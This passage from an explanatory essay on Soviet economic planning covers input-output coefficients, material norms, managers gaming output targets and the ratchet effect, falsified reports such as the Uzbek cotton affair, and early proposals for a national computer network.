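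Some goods had no central balance. According to Said, administrators often limited their analysis to the 10,000 most important goods. A shortage of something outside that list could leave a factory idle for months, even if planned supply matched planned use for every good on the list.

Annual totals also hid when goods were available. Ships could supply the far north only in the months when the Arctic Ocean was navigable, so goods that arrived at the port in November counted towards the year's balance but were no use until the next season. The problem was worse for grain, because a balance for the calendar year added the grain already in store to the harvest expected that autumn. If the country had 150 million tonnes in store on 1 January and expected to harvest 200 million, the balance showed 350 million tonnes of resources. But almost all of the new harvest had to last through the following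 year, so most of the 350 million tonnes could not be used in the year the balance covered.

### Norms from past use

In principle, engineers could derive the norms for materials from each product's design and manufacturing process. Gosplan had a department for norms and a research institute that wrote general instructions for setting them, which the ministries' technological institutes adapted to their own branches. Kushnirsky, who worked at Gosplan's research institute, wrote that Gosplan and the ministries still based norms on what factories had used in the past, with a correction for greater efficiency.

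A norm of this kind carries old waste forward. Suppose two factories make the same part, which takes 1 tonne of steel if nobody wastes any. Last year the first factory used 1.1 tonnes and the second used 1. If planners set each norm 2 per cent below last year's use, the first factory is allowed 1.078 tonnes, which is still too generous, and the second is allowed 0.98, which is impossible. Substitution adds to the error, because a factory that has to use thick sheet when thin sheet is unavailable uses more steel per part, and the next norm is based on that higher figure.

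In the late 1970s a large project set out to process the norms by computer. It took much labour and money, but Kushnirsky called it "relatively unproductive". The work held little interest for researchers, so the institutes could not attract skilled specialists. More damagingly, the institutes had no close contact with production. A computer could store and sort the norms, but somebody still had to find out at the factories how much steel a part really needed. Kushnirsky thought that under these conditions relying on past use might be the only reasonable policy.

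The norms also did not fit together. French specialists who studied Gosplan in the 1970s concluded that its staff were in effect solving by hand the equations that link all the branches of an economy. Grebnev replies that the staff lacked the table of coefficients those equations require. For electricity, they had norms for the largest users, such as aluminium plants and municipal services, and grouped everyone else as "other". For copper, pig iron and steel, they had norms for different sets of users, so the users left in "other" differed too. Norms formed a connected system only inside a single workshop or factory, where they described an actual process.

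### Coal, electricity and one wrong coefficient

The equations that the French visitors had in mind come from input-output analysis, which was developed by the Russian-born American economist Wassily Leontief. In his Nobel lecture, *Structure of the World Economy* (1973), Leontief described an economy as a system of interdependent processes, each of which uses some of the others' outputs. Power stations, for example, burn coal.

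Take an invented economy with two industries. The table below gives the amount of each product that an industry uses to make one unit of its own:

| Used per unit of output | Coal industry | Power industry |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Electricity | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two industries first have to produce the 60 units of each product that households and other final users want. That production uses 30 units of coal and 30 of electricity, which the industries also have to make. Making those takes another 15 of each, which in turn take 7.5 of each, and so on. These are the same rounds of corrections that passed from one material balance to another in the steel example. Together with the original 60, they bring the total to 120 units of each product.

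Algebra gives the answer without the rounds. If x is the list of outputs, A the table of coefficients and d the list of final demands, then total output has to cover both what industry uses and what final users want:

x = Ax + d, and therefore x = (I − A)⁻¹d

Here I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the power of −1 stands for the inverse, the matrix version of dividing by I − A. In this case:

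(I − A)⁻¹ = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.67, 1.33]]

The first column shows that supplying one more unit of coal to final users requires producing 1.5 units of coal and 0.67 units of electricity, including everything the two industries use along the way. Multiplying the whole table by a final demand of 60 units of each product gives an output of 120 units of each.

Now suppose that power stations really use 0.36 units of coal per unit of electricity instead of 0.3. Both industries meet their targets of 120. The coal industry uses 24 units of its own coal, as planned, but the power stations burn 43.2 instead of 36. That leaves 52.8 units for final users, 12 per cent less than the 60 they expected. To supply the full 60 of each product, the country would have had to produce 131.25 units of coal and 125 of electricity. An error in one coefficient therefore made both targets too low.

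Such an error can arise even when every measurement is correct. Suppose coal-fired stations burn 0.6 units of coal per unit of electricity and hydroelectric stations burn none. If each kind supplies half of the electricity, the average is 0.3. If a drought reduces the hydroelectric share to 40 per cent, the average rises to 0.36, although no station has changed how it works. Grebnev recalls that several dry years in Siberia cut output at the country's largest hydroelectric stations, which upset the plans for aluminium and other products that need a lot of electricity.

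Aggregation causes this problem in any country. UNIDO's *International Comparisons of Interindustry Data* (1969) grew out of a 1965 meeting of experts, including Leontief, on how far developing countries could borrow coefficients from elsewhere. Its foreword warns that differences in product mix, relative prices and scale of production must all be removed before coefficients can be compared as facts about technology. Leontief's method does little harm when used to describe last year's economy, but a planner uses last year's averages to set targets for a year in which the mix will be different.

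### The Soviet tables

The Soviet Union had started early. TsSU compiled a table of the links between branches of the economy for 1923–24, and its head published a report on the table in 1925. Leontief, then a 19-year-old graduate of Leningrad University, reviewed the report the same year. The next Soviet table was for 1959. Ideological inhibitions against the technique partly explain the gap, and *Reconstruction of Soviet Statistics* dates their official end to the late 1950s.

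TsSU then made tables for 1966 and 1972. All three described years that were already over, and TsSU published them only in part. Western economists filled in the gaps and used the results eagerly. A 1973 bibliography lists 74 Western studies of Soviet input-output from 1962 to 1972. Gillula (1984) worked on methods for reconstructing nine more tables for individual republics, because the basic flows between their industries had never been published. Kushnirsky thought Americans had used the Soviet tables more than the Soviet Union had.

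Gosplan tried to get coefficients for future years in 1972 and 1973, when it was preparing a plan for 1976 to 1990. Every ministry had to state how much material and energy it would use from each other ministry per unit of output. The ministries' research institutes took the output that their ministry expected or wanted, worked out the inputs it would request for that output, and divided the inputs by the output.

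Each coefficient was accurate only for the target used to calculate it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ministry needs 10 units of coal to heat its buildings and another 0.2 for each unit it produces. For an output of 100 it requests 30 units, so its institute reports a coefficient of 0.3. If Gosplan then raises the target to 120, the coefficient implies that the ministry needs 36 units of coal, when it needs only 34. A change in the mix of products could cause larger errors. The institutes would have had to recalculate the coefficients whenever Gosplan changed a ministry's targets, and changing targets was much of Gosplan's work. Kushnirsky reports that Gosplan regarded the project as largely a failure, because the repeated calculations would have cost too much for the gains the researchers had promised. The plan for 1976 to 1990 also got no further than proposals.

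Safronov gives a more favourable account of the coefficients. Those in Gosplan's input-output models came from the Comprehensive Programme of Scientific and Technical Progress, which dozens of research institutes worked on and revised every five years from 1972. He thinks this gave the forecasts a scientific basis. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a forecast for a whole branch can be useful for comparing growth rates over fifteen years but far too coarse for working out how much sheet steel a factory will need in March.

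### What planners did with input-output models

Gosplan's computing centre made modest use of input-output models. From 1972 it ran one with about 290 lines to adjust the annual targets in the 1971–1975 plan. The most important products were in physical units and the rest in money. The centre used the model to find the balanced plan closest to the original five-year targets, measured by the sum of the squared differences. The planners therefore did not have to decide how much a tonne of steel was worth to the country. Grebnev, who took part, recalls that Kossov did the real optimising himself, using priorities he never wrote down.

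Another model, for planning five years ahead, did need an objective. Its solution first held back consumption to fund investment, then abruptly froze investment so that consumption could rise before the five years were over. This plan was optimal for the objective but of little practical use, because it neglected the years that followed. The planners added minimum levels for consumption in the early years and investment in the later ones. For fifteen-year forecasts, they used a table of only 18 branches and did without optimisation. Yakov Urinson, who helped develop these models, told his colleagues to look at which way a result moved when they changed an assumption, not at the figures themselves.

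In *A Model of Interindustry in the USSR*, Yaremenko, Ershov and Smyshlyaev found that ordinary input-output methods needed extending before Soviet planners could use them, because some products were in short supply and others in relative surplus. In a shortage, what an industry used depended partly on what it could get. Their 18-branch model allowed for this, closely matched the economy's development from 1950 to 1975, and was used in the exploratory stages of planning.

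Gosplan's staff had good reason to prefer material balances for the plan itself. A balance compares what producers can supply with what users need, and the two sets of figures come from different places. If they disagree, the planner learns that something is wrong. An input-output model calculates output from demand, so its two sides always agree. In the coal example, the outputs of 120 and 120 balanced even though the coefficient was wrong. A planner who had separately asked the power stations for their needs might have received 43.2 and noticed the gap.

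Planners also used balances to compare output targets with factory capacity and investment plans, whereas the model needed some of these figures as inputs to calculate the others. Above all, the model started from final demand, which planners knew less well than output. They were used to working with "satisfied" demand, the part of users' requests that the expected output could cover, which was usually less than the full amount requested.

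Kushnirsky agreed that input-output tables could not replace balances, and criticised the economists who had proposed it. But he thought the planners had missed what the tables could do well. Regular tables would have let them compare the full cost of different products, including everything used at earlier stages. The 1.5 and 0.67 in the coal example are figures of this kind, and no single balance contains them.

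### Codes, definitions and late reports

Reports from thousands of enterprises had to use the same names for the same things before anyone could combine them. Enterprises reported both to their ministries, which organised the data by branch, and to the local offices of TsSU, which organised them mainly by territory. The two sets of reports used different forms and came at different intervals. A computer could match them only if each product and enterprise had the same code in both.

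Kushnirsky reported in 1981 that classifications of manufactured goods, enterprises and production processes existed. A standard classification of the terms and indicators used in planning had been in preparation for many years but was still unfinished. Without it, two honest reports could give different figures for the same factory. Suppose a factory finishes and sells goods worth 100 roubles and has another 20 roubles' worth half-finished on the shop floor. Its gross output, which includes unfinished goods, is 120 roubles, but its sales are 100. If a clerk enters both figures as "output", the computer will treat them as the same measure.

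Other categories had little to do with how anyone used the goods. Marxist theory divided production into means of production and consumer goods, and planners had to divide every industry's output this way. But electricity, petrol, nails and sugar could go to either factories or households, so TsSU issued estimates of the shares for such products. Two sections of Gosplan used these estimates to split the national total. Kushnirsky doubted the precision of the result.

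Cleaning up the data could take far longer than using it. Said mentions a researcher who complained that this work took 90 per cent of his time and left 10 per cent for modelling.

Planners also had to start from an estimate of how the current year would end. In the 1970s and 1980s the ministries sent Gosplan their proposals for the next year's plan around the middle of the current one, long before the harvest was in. Suppose planners expected a factory to make 100 machines and set a target of 104 for the following year, a rise of 4 per cent. If the factory made only 97, the same target required a rise of more than 7 per cent. Gosplan corrected many targets once it knew the actual harvest and the resulting plans for foreign trade, but according to Grebnev it finished doing so only in March, when nearly a quarter of the plan year had passed.

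Grebnev describes this as planning "from the achieved level", in which officials mostly decided how much to change existing quantities rather than setting them afresh. Safronov rejects the popular idea that they mechanically added a few per cent to everything. He says balances and models gave different branches different growth rates, and he is probably right, but even a carefully chosen rate gives the wrong target when planners apply it to a wrong starting figure.

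Faster reporting would not have captured everything, because much of what planners knew was not in any report. Gosplan's senior specialists knew the factories in their branch, the equipment in each and the people who ran them. Vladimir Bezrukov, who headed the computing centre in the 1980s, told Safronov about one specialist's response to the computer's solution to a freight problem. The specialist agreed that the calculation was correct, but pointed out that two of the roads were useless because their bridges could not carry a cement lorry. Older specialists passed such knowledge on by word of mouth, and when one retired without training a successor, part of it was lost.

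### What did people want to buy?

The planners' figures were weakest on what consumers wanted. Planners based the quantities of goods for shops largely on the previous year's deliveries, adjusted for newer information. The retail trade plan began as a sum of money, and officials decided which goods would make it up only when they allocated resources.

Kossov did not think this was the main problem. He told Safronov that every specialist in a branch knew which goods were short. Planners studied shop sales and projected them forward. They also looked at what people bought in richer countries, assuming that Soviet citizens would want similar things as their incomes rose. During public discussions of the five-year plan, Gosplan received sacks of letters, and its staff counted how often people mentioned each problem. Planners also tried to raise output of whatever sold best on the black market.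 Safronov therefore considers the lack of feedback that Mises and Hayek stressed less serious in practice than the difficulty of acting on what planners already knew.

According to Kossov, planners could expand a consumer industry only if each rouble of investment yielded enough extra goods, three roubles' worth in his example. Something that everybody wanted might therefore stay scarce because it failed this test, and better surveys of demand would not have helped.

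But none of these sources could show a planner how much more to make. If a shop receives 1,000 pairs of winter boots and sells them all, its records show sales of 1,000 whether 1,000 people wanted them or 3,000. Some of those who went without will have bought something else, which then looks more popular than it is. Letters and black-market prices can show that boots are scarce, but a planner can't work out from complaints how many pairs of each size people would buy, or what they would give up for them. Knowing that boots are scarce might be enough for an official choosing which factory to build next, but an optimal planner needed a figure for every good in the objective function.

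Kantorovich acknowledged the difficulty in his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (1975). He said that the data for a model often contained "considerable errors", and that some did not exist because nobody had needed them before. He had worried less about such errors in 1939. He also admitted that models described industrial production better than demand and consumer preferences. As one solution, he suggested optimising the industrial part of the plan and leaving consumption to experts working by traditional methods.

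## Why did enterprises hide capacity and misreport results?

Soviet directors had much stronger reasons to meet the plan target than to please the people who used their goods. According to research from the 1950s that Harrison (2010) cites in *Forging Success*, missing the monthly output plan by one percentage point cost a director a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200 per cent. Repeated failure could bring a reprimand or a transfer. A dissatisfied customer was much less of a threat. Kushnirsky reports that buyers accepted whatever terms suited their suppliers because they feared that the next delivery would not come.

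### Nails, pumps and flats

The best-known story about such targets concerns a nail factory. When planners set its target by number, it made only tiny nails, and when they switched to weight, only huge ones. A cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, apparently from 1954, shows a manager with a single gigantic nail hanging from a crane. In 1957 the American magazine *Newsweek* reported the story as fact and placed the factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga. *Newsweek* is a weak source for it, though, because the passage people usually quote names no manager and gives no date.

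Less colourful cases have better evidence. Ellman's *Planning Problems in the USSR* describes a chemical equipment factory in Tambov that avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and its target was in tonnes. The book also describes the mills that preferred thick pipes to thin ones.

Before 1965, most factories' main target was gross output in roubles. This included unfinished goods, so a factory could meet its target by starting many products and finishing few. Kushnirsky adds that managers understated their unfinished goods when planning the year and overstated them when reporting on it.

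Builders also counted unfinished buildings as complete. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Chelyabinsk accepted as complete 36 blocks of flats totalling 50,000 square metres. The blocks lacked floors, plaster, water, drains and heating, and some had no roofs. Harrison found the case in the files of the Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by members. City officials had shared a million-rouble bonus for fulfilling the 1959 plan, and repairs to the housing added that year had already cost 11 million roubles.

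### The 1965 reform

In October 1965 the government replaced gross output with sales revenue as the main measure of an enterprise's success, so goods now counted only when a buyer accepted them. The reform also cut the number of compulsory targets, gave profit a larger role, and let enterprises keep part of their profit for bonuses, housing and investment. Reformers hoped directors would start paying attention to demand.

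Buyers still could not refuse poor goods without risking their supplies. The State Arbitration Committee heard thousands of complaints about broken contracts every year, and according to Kushnirsky the injured party was always a buyer. Sales targets also rewarded enterprises for using expensive materials, because the price included their cost.

An invented example shows how the choice of measure changes what a factory makes. Suppose a factory can make any of four pumps in the same machine time. Apart from the weights, the figures are in roubles:

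| Pump | Weight, kg | Materials | Wages | Profit | Price | Wages plus profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 10 | **8** | 38 | 18 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 8 | 4 | **72** | 12 |
| C | 80 | 25 | 20 | 3 | 48 | **23** |
| D | **120** | 30 | 9 | 2 | 41 | 11 |

A director with a weight target makes pump D, one with a sales target makes pump B, and one with a profit target makes pump A. Net output, in the last column, excludes the cost of materials, and a director judged on it makes pump C. The director cannot tell from any of these figures which pump customers need.

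Kushnirsky describes the same pattern in practice. Under the sales target, enterprises chose to make goods that used a lot of material or many bought-in parts, and could exceed their plans in roubles while making fewer items than planned. Rising prices helped them. The average price of a machine tool rose 42.5 per cent between 1975 and 1980. Whenever electricity and gas producers were behind on sales towards the end of the year, they pressed their customers to take more, and the government abolished the sales target for those two industries in 1974 and 1975.

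Planners answered each problem with another control. They brought back compulsory targets for labour productivity in 1973 and added one for the share of high-quality goods in 1976. They also began to cut bonuses when enterprises missed deliveries, which took 128 million roubles out of the bonus funds in 1979 but had little effect on deliveries. That year the government also made productivity, measured by net output, one of the main criteria, and Kushnirsky predicted that enterprises would turn to labour-intensive goods. The number of products with centrally planned allotments, which had fallen from about 4,000 before the reform to 2,700 by the end of the 1960s, was back at about 4,000 by 1981.

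### Spare steel and spare workers

A director would lose the bonus if the factory missed its plan, even if a supplier was at fault. Directors protected themselves by keeping more materials, machines and workers than they needed. They had to hide these reserves, since planners who learned of them would have put them to use. Harrison's files include a textile factory near Vladimir that met its plan in 1952 with equipment missing from its official records, and an Uzbek farm that inflated its reported cotton yields in 1958 by growing cotton on undeclared land.

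This insurance did far more harm to the country than to any one director. Suppose ten factories each keep 20 tonnes of spare steel, and in a normal year two of them receive 20 tonnes less than they were due. Together the factories hold 200 tonnes in reserve and use 40. The other 160 tonnes sit in warehouses while planners look for enough steel to meet planned needs, and the resulting shortages give every director another reason to hoard.

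The 1965 reform tried to make hoarding expensive by charging enterprises for their equipment and stocks. The charge came out of profit, so in theory a factory with less idle steel would have more left for bonuses. But successful enterprises had to hand over any profit left after paying the charge and filling their bonus funds, and this remainder was sometimes eight to ten times as large as the charge. If such a factory sold its spare steel and paid a smaller charge, it had to hand over more profit. The charge did burden failing enterprises, but they received help from the state budget. Kushnirsky criticised the reform more generally for offering managers rewards for success without ever making them pay for the resources they wasted.

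A trial at the Shchekino chemical plant gives some idea of how many spare workers a factory might have. From 1967 the plant had a fixed wage fund, and if it met its targets with fewer people, it could share the savings among the remaining staff. In less than two years it shed 853 workers, roughly a tenth of its workforce by Kushnirsky's estimate. The ministry helped them find other jobs. The Party's Central Committee approved the results and extended the trial to several more plants, but the trial ended in the early 1970s. Officials could find jobs for a few hundred workers, but they feared layoffs throughout the economy.

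### When a good year makes the next one harder

Planning from the achieved level gave managers another reason to produce less than they could. Suppose a factory's bonus rises by one rouble for each unit above its target and falls by one rouble for each unit below. Ten extra units this year earn ten roubles. If planners respond by raising every later target by five units, a given output will earn five roubles less in each later year than it otherwise would have. A manager who stays one more year is still five roubles ahead, and one who stays two breaks even. After ten more years, the manager has lost 40 roubles by producing the extra units, besides the effort of making them.

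The same arithmetic applies each year, so a manager with a long career ahead does best to hide the ten units until the last two years in the job. Economists call the lost effort the ratchet effect. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) called the practice that causes it, basing new targets on past performance, an almost universal feature of economic planning.

The false reports in Harrison's files fit this account. In the 16 cases that give a figure, managers who had invented output claimed a median of 100.9 per cent of the plan, although a larger claim would have brought a larger bonus. They may also have thought that a small lie would be easier to hide.

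Workers on piece rates face a similar problem when an employer cuts the rate for anyone who works fast. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found a substantial ratchet effect in an experiment without labour-market competition, and almost none once they introduced competition. A worker who can move to another employer has less to fear from a harsher target, but Soviet enterprises could not leave their ministry for one with easier plans.

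### Paying for an honest answer

In 1971 the government introduced a bonus scheme meant to get managers to reveal what they could produce. The American economist Martin Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, reduced it to three steps. Planners first set a provisional target t₀ and a basic bonus B₀. The manager then chooses a target t, which changes the planned bonus at a rate β:

planned bonus = B₀ + β(t − t₀)

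At the end of the year, the factory has produced y. Output above the chosen target earns an extra α a unit, and each unit of shortfall costs γ:

- if y is at least t, actual bonus = planned bonus + α(y − t)
- if y is below t, actual bonus = planned bonus − γ(t − y)

The scheme needs 0 < α < β < γ, so that an enterprise earns a larger bonus for each unit of output it promised (β) than for each unit beyond its promise (α), and loses more for each promised unit it fails to deliver (γ) than it earned by promising it. The official rules required α to be at least 30 per cent below β, and γ to be at least 30 per cent above β.

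Suppose the provisional target is 100 units, the basic bonus is 1,000 roubles, and the rates α, β and γ are 5, 10 and 15 roubles. The manager knows that the factory can make 120:

| Target chosen | Planned bonus | Adjustment for actual output | Bonus received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | +100 | 1,100 |
| 110 | 1,100 | +50 | 1,150 |
| 120 | 1,200 | 0 | **1,200** |
| 130 | 1,300 | −150 | 1,150 |

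A factory is paid most when its target equals what it will actually make. Raising the target by one unit always gains β, but it loses a smaller amount, α, while the target is below that output and a larger amount, γ, once the target is above it.

When output is uncertain, the manager has to weigh these two effects. Raising the target by a unit gains β − α if the factory reaches it and loses γ − β if it does not. The best target is the one at which the expected gain and loss are equal, which happens when

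probability of reaching the target = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

With rates of 5, 10 and 15 this is one half, so the manager should name the level the factory has an even chance of reaching. Planners who need a safer figure, perhaps because many other factories depend on the product, can raise γ.

According to Kushnirsky, the 1965 reform had already paid a higher rate for planned output than for output above the plan, but enterprises responded by setting even lower targets. One reason he gave was that managers could make up for the lower rate by exceeding the plan by more. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where each unit is worth more if the manager has promised it. His other reason, the risk of punishment, is more convincing. If reprimands and career damage make each missing unit feel like a loss of 55 roubles instead of 15, the best target is one that the factory has a 45/50, or 90%, chance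 of reaching.

Even without such punishments, the scheme works only if planners do not use the manager's answer to set harder targets later. Suppose each extra unit in the chosen target raises every later provisional target by half a unit, while the basic bonus stays the same. The manager gains β this year and loses half of β in every later year. After two such years the gain is gone, as in the ratchet example. Raising β does not help, because it increases the loss in proportion to the gain.

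Weitzman knew about this problem but left it out of his calculation. He thought the new scheme made it much less acute, because officials were to fix the provisional targets and rates for five years at a time. But to do so, they would have had to keep paying 1,200 roubles for an output they now knew was easy. Kushnirsky reports that the rates for meeting the same target in fact varied substantially over time. Snowberger's *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1977) extended the analysis to two periods, with planners adjusting the provisional target to past results. Later theorists, including Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, assumed that planners typically revise a scheme in light of a firm's performance.

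### False accounts in the archives

Some managers met their targets by reporting output they had not produced, which Russians called *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Before the archives opened, most of the evidence came from emigrants, who generally described false reporting as widespread but small in scale. Harrison checked this against two sets of official records.

One set of cases came from a campaign that followed a secret decree of July 1946. Courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947, and the justice ministries sent Moscow summaries of 59. The other set was 101 Party investigations from 1943 to 1962, and investigators upheld the allegations in 88 of them. Where the records gave a percentage, fraud averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the Party cases.

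Officials chose which trials to summarise and which complaints to investigate, and they probably favoured serious cases, so these averages do not mean that Soviet output was a quarter smaller than reported. Only ten of the 59 trial summaries gave the fraud as a share of the plan. Harrison infers that hundreds of small frauds went unreported for every one in the files, but he relies partly on surveys of misconduct among scientists, so the inference is little more than a guess. The files are better evidence that large frauds occurred and could last. Those in the Party cases lasted seven to eight months on average.

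They also show how the frauds worked. In 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported on the last day of August that it had fulfilled its plan for the month, then took until 15 September to finish the tanks, which left it behind for September as well. The regional Party secretary found out, but told the director to catch up quietly instead of reporting him. The false September report then won the factory third prize in a national competition. Its workers knew the prize was undeserved, and their grumbling probably exposed the fraud.

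Some frauds left matching entries in the books of buyer and seller. In November 1960 officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine did not have enough potatoes to meet the plan. They gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tonnes that the farms would supposedly store until spring, and the state purchasing office paid 340 roubles a tonne. If the potatoes did not appear, the farms were to buy them back at the retail price of 700 roubles a tonne. None appeared, so the farms paid 1.4 million roubles after receiving 680,000, a loss of 720,000. On paper, the farms had met their delivery plan and the purchasing office had bought and sold 2,000 tonnes at the usual margin, but the cities of eastern Ukraine got no potatoes from the deal.

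The same thing happened on a larger scale in Riazan province, south-east of Moscow, after Khrushchev set out to match American meat consumption by 1965. The province's Party leader, Aleksei Larionov, promised enormous increases in meat deliveries, and other regions copied him. Farms slaughtered breeding stock and horses, counted future deliveries as present ones, and resold meat to the state after it had already been recorded as bought. The scandal became public in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself.

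Penalties depended mostly on timing. The courts sentenced four people to death in the 1946–47 campaign, but four out of five upheld Party cases ended with a transfer to another post or a milder penalty. Many superiors had known about the frauds and benefited from them.

Harrison found that cases of false reporting came in waves, with peaks during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. The cases were also larger in peak years, which suggests that fraud itself had increased, not just the effort to catch it. This counts against Alec Nove's suggestion that managers cheated about as much every year, which would have left growth rates roughly right. It also means that planners could not correct the reports by taking off the same percentage every year.

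### The Uzbek cotton affair

The largest known case involved the leadership of a republic. Uzbekistan was the Soviet Union's main supplier of cotton, and the five-year plan that began in 1976 required it to produce six million tonnes of raw cotton a year. Sharaf Rashidov, who had led the republic's Communist Party since 1959, and the officials around him needed to meet that target to keep their standing in Moscow.

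Enterprises reported cotton that did not exist. According to Cucciolla's *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization* (2017), the state paid for 270,000 to 340,000 tonnes of it every year, and the fraud cost almost four billion roubles between 1976 and 1983. If those tonnes were raw cotton, they were about 5 per cent of the target. This is a much smaller share than in Harrison's average case, but it was enough to make a failed plan count as fulfilled.

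A fraud this large needed many participants, because someone had to record deliveries of cotton that didn't exist, someone had to accept them, and officials higher up had to pass the figures on. Investigators told the Los Angeles Times, in *New Uzbek Anti-Corruption Arrests Told*, that hundreds and perhaps thousands of people spent most of their time passing bribes and arranging cover-ups. The official investigations involved more than 20,000 people in the republic, and one historian puts the number affected directly or indirectly at over 58,000. The investigations also led to a twelve-year sentence in 1988 for Yuri Churbanov, a former first deputy minister of internal affairs and the son-in-law of the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

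Brezhnev had tolerated much of this. His successor, Yuri Andropov, began a campaign against corruption, and in 1983 a case in Bukhara exposed how far it had spread among Uzbek officials. Prosecutors and the KGB at first worked quietly and left the republic's leadership in place. Rashidov died that year. In June 1984 the Uzbek Party began a general purge, and by January 1985 it had removed 40 of its 65 provincial secretaries. From 1986 Moscow sent hundreds of officials, mostly Russians, to replace Uzbeks. Two investigators, Telman Gdlian and Nikolai Ivanov, made the affair famous across the country.

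The investigation itself became a scandal. In 1989 the deputy prosecutor general accused Gdlian and Ivanov of extracting confessions, including by torture. A commission in Uzbekistan reviewed more than 40,000 documents and worked with the republic's supreme court to clear almost 3,500 prisoners. The republic's new leader, Islam Karimov, presented the affair as repression by Moscow. The number accused is therefore a poor guide to the number who falsified figures, although some of the cotton reported never existed. Cucciolla's dissertation, *The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia*, stresses that only part of the corruption concerned cotton and that many of the officials involved were not Uzbeks.

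The practice may have outlived the Soviet Union. In 2018 an anonymous worker at a collection point in Andijan province alleged that people were hiding bags of sand in cotton deliveries to add weight (Kun.uz, *Cotton harvest is mixed with sand bags in Andijan*). The worker said managers had told staff who complained to do their jobs quietly, and that the order came from the head of the district, who feared a reprimand from the head of the province.

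### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart stated the general rule that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. This is usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before anyone sets a target, a factory that ships more tonnes of equipment probably supplies more useful equipment. Once the director's bonus depends on tonnes, the easiest way to ship more may be to keep making the heavy model.

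A better algorithm does not solve this problem, because it still relies on the enterprises' reports. In the earlier steel example, the best plan gave 40 tonnes to machine-building and 60 to construction, for 340 points. Suppose machine-building claims that it needs 50 tonnes for the urgent work that really takes 40. By its own figures it still earns 3.2 points a tonne, compared with construction's 3, so any correct optimisation method will give it the 50 tonnes. Construction gets the other 50, and the total falls to 310. Machine-building then does exactly the work it promised and keeps the spare ten tonnes in its warehouse. Its results match its report, so the computer cannot detect the false claim.

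Computers could have caught some false reports by comparing similar factories or by matching each seller's deliveries against the buyer's receipts. But matching records would not have exposed the false report about the Ovruch potatoes, because both sides' books agreed, so somebody had to look in the store. Gosplan did send teams to selected factories to measure their real capacity. Kushnirsky, whose institute ran these inspections, thought they worked better than the institute's parallel attempt to find a formula for how demanding a plan was.

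Using the data faster can even make managers more secretive. In the ratchet example, planners added half of any improvement to later targets, so a manager who revealed an improvement lost out only if they stayed in the job for more than two further years. If a computer let planners add the whole improvement at once, the manager would lose out by staying more than one.

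## Why was the national computer network never built?

The cyberneticians wanted factories to send their reports to Moscow by wire instead of on paper. Between 1959 and 1980, they and government agencies drew up several designs for a national network to do this. The last called for 200 regional computing centres, of which the government had built 21 by 1985.

### Kitov's Red Book

Kitov founded the defence ministry's first computing centre in 1954, and it did the ballistic calculations for the first satellites. In a 1958 pamphlet, he suggested joining the country's computing centres into a single service, whose machines would exchange messages to replace the letters sent between offices. In 1959, while deputy head of the centre, he wrote to Khrushchev twice. According to Glushkova and Zhabin (2017), in *ОГАС В. М. Глушкова* ("V. M. Glushkov's OGAS"), the second letter included a plan, the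 "Red Book", to connect all the computers in the country. The network would work on economic and military problems in peacetime and switch entirely to defence in an emergency.

According to Gerovitch, Kitov wanted an underground network of military computer centres, which would have little to process in peacetime and could lend their spare capacity to economists. The armed forces did not want civilian work on military machines. Economic planners would also have lost their computers at the outbreak of a war, when they had the most to recalculate.

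Mamali (2017), reviewing Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*, reports that neither of Kitov's letters reached Khrushchev. Kitov faced a show trial, the Party expelled him, and he lost his military post. Mamali presents this as punishment for crossing the border between military and civilian affairs. But in the Red Book Kitov also sharply criticised the defence ministry's leaders for their slowness with computers. That criticism probably did him more harm than the proposal itself, since Berg's council published his essay on a national network two years later.

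### One network for every kind of message

In 1962 Aleksandr Kharkevich, director of the Academy of Sciences' institute for information transmission, proposed a unified communications system. It would have carried telephone calls, telegrams, television and computer data over the same lines in the same digital form. Kitov's network would have needed a similar system to connect its centres.

Kharkevich argued that the information a country has to handle grows at least as fast as the square of its industrial output. This seemed plausible because doubling the number of factories roughly quadruples the number of possible connections between them. Ten factories form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. Most pairs of factories never trade, however, so the rule was more a warning about rapid growth than a measurement of it.

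Glushkov, the director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, made a similar forecast that year. He estimated that if planners went on using paper, the planning bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980. Planners managed with far fewer people than he had forecast by putting hundreds of products on one line of a balance.

### Glushkov's three tiers

In September 1963 the government set up a scientific council on the use of computers in the economy, with Glushkov at its head. The following year its scientists finished a preliminary design for a Unified State Network of Computing Centres. (The name OGAS came into use only in the early 1970s.) The fullest history of the project is Kuteinikov (2011), *Проект общегосударственной автоматизированной системы управления советской экономикой* ("The project for a national automated system of managing the Soviet economy"), a dissertation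 based on government archives and a surviving copy of the design. The network was to have three tiers:

1. Computing centres and collection points at enterprises would gather economic data and send it up.
2. Centres in the large industrial cities would process the data for their regions and pass on the results.
3. A head centre in Moscow would run the network and work directly for the highest government bodies.

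According to Bodrova and Kalinov, the network was to have 200 regional centres and about 20,000 local terminals, all exchanging data over existing telephone lines.

The design suited the economy after Khrushchev's 1957 reform, which put regional councils in charge of most of industry. Each region would have its own computer centre, and Moscow would use their results to calculate an optimal plan for the whole country. Kuteinikov concludes that the main reason for the project was the disruption of supplies between regions. A network could coordinate the regions without bringing back the ministries.

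The scientists expected automation to let up to a million people move from accounting, planning and supply to production. They wanted a new state committee to run the network, and agencies to have their own systems only in exceptional cases. Gosplan and TsSU would therefore have depended on another agency's computers.

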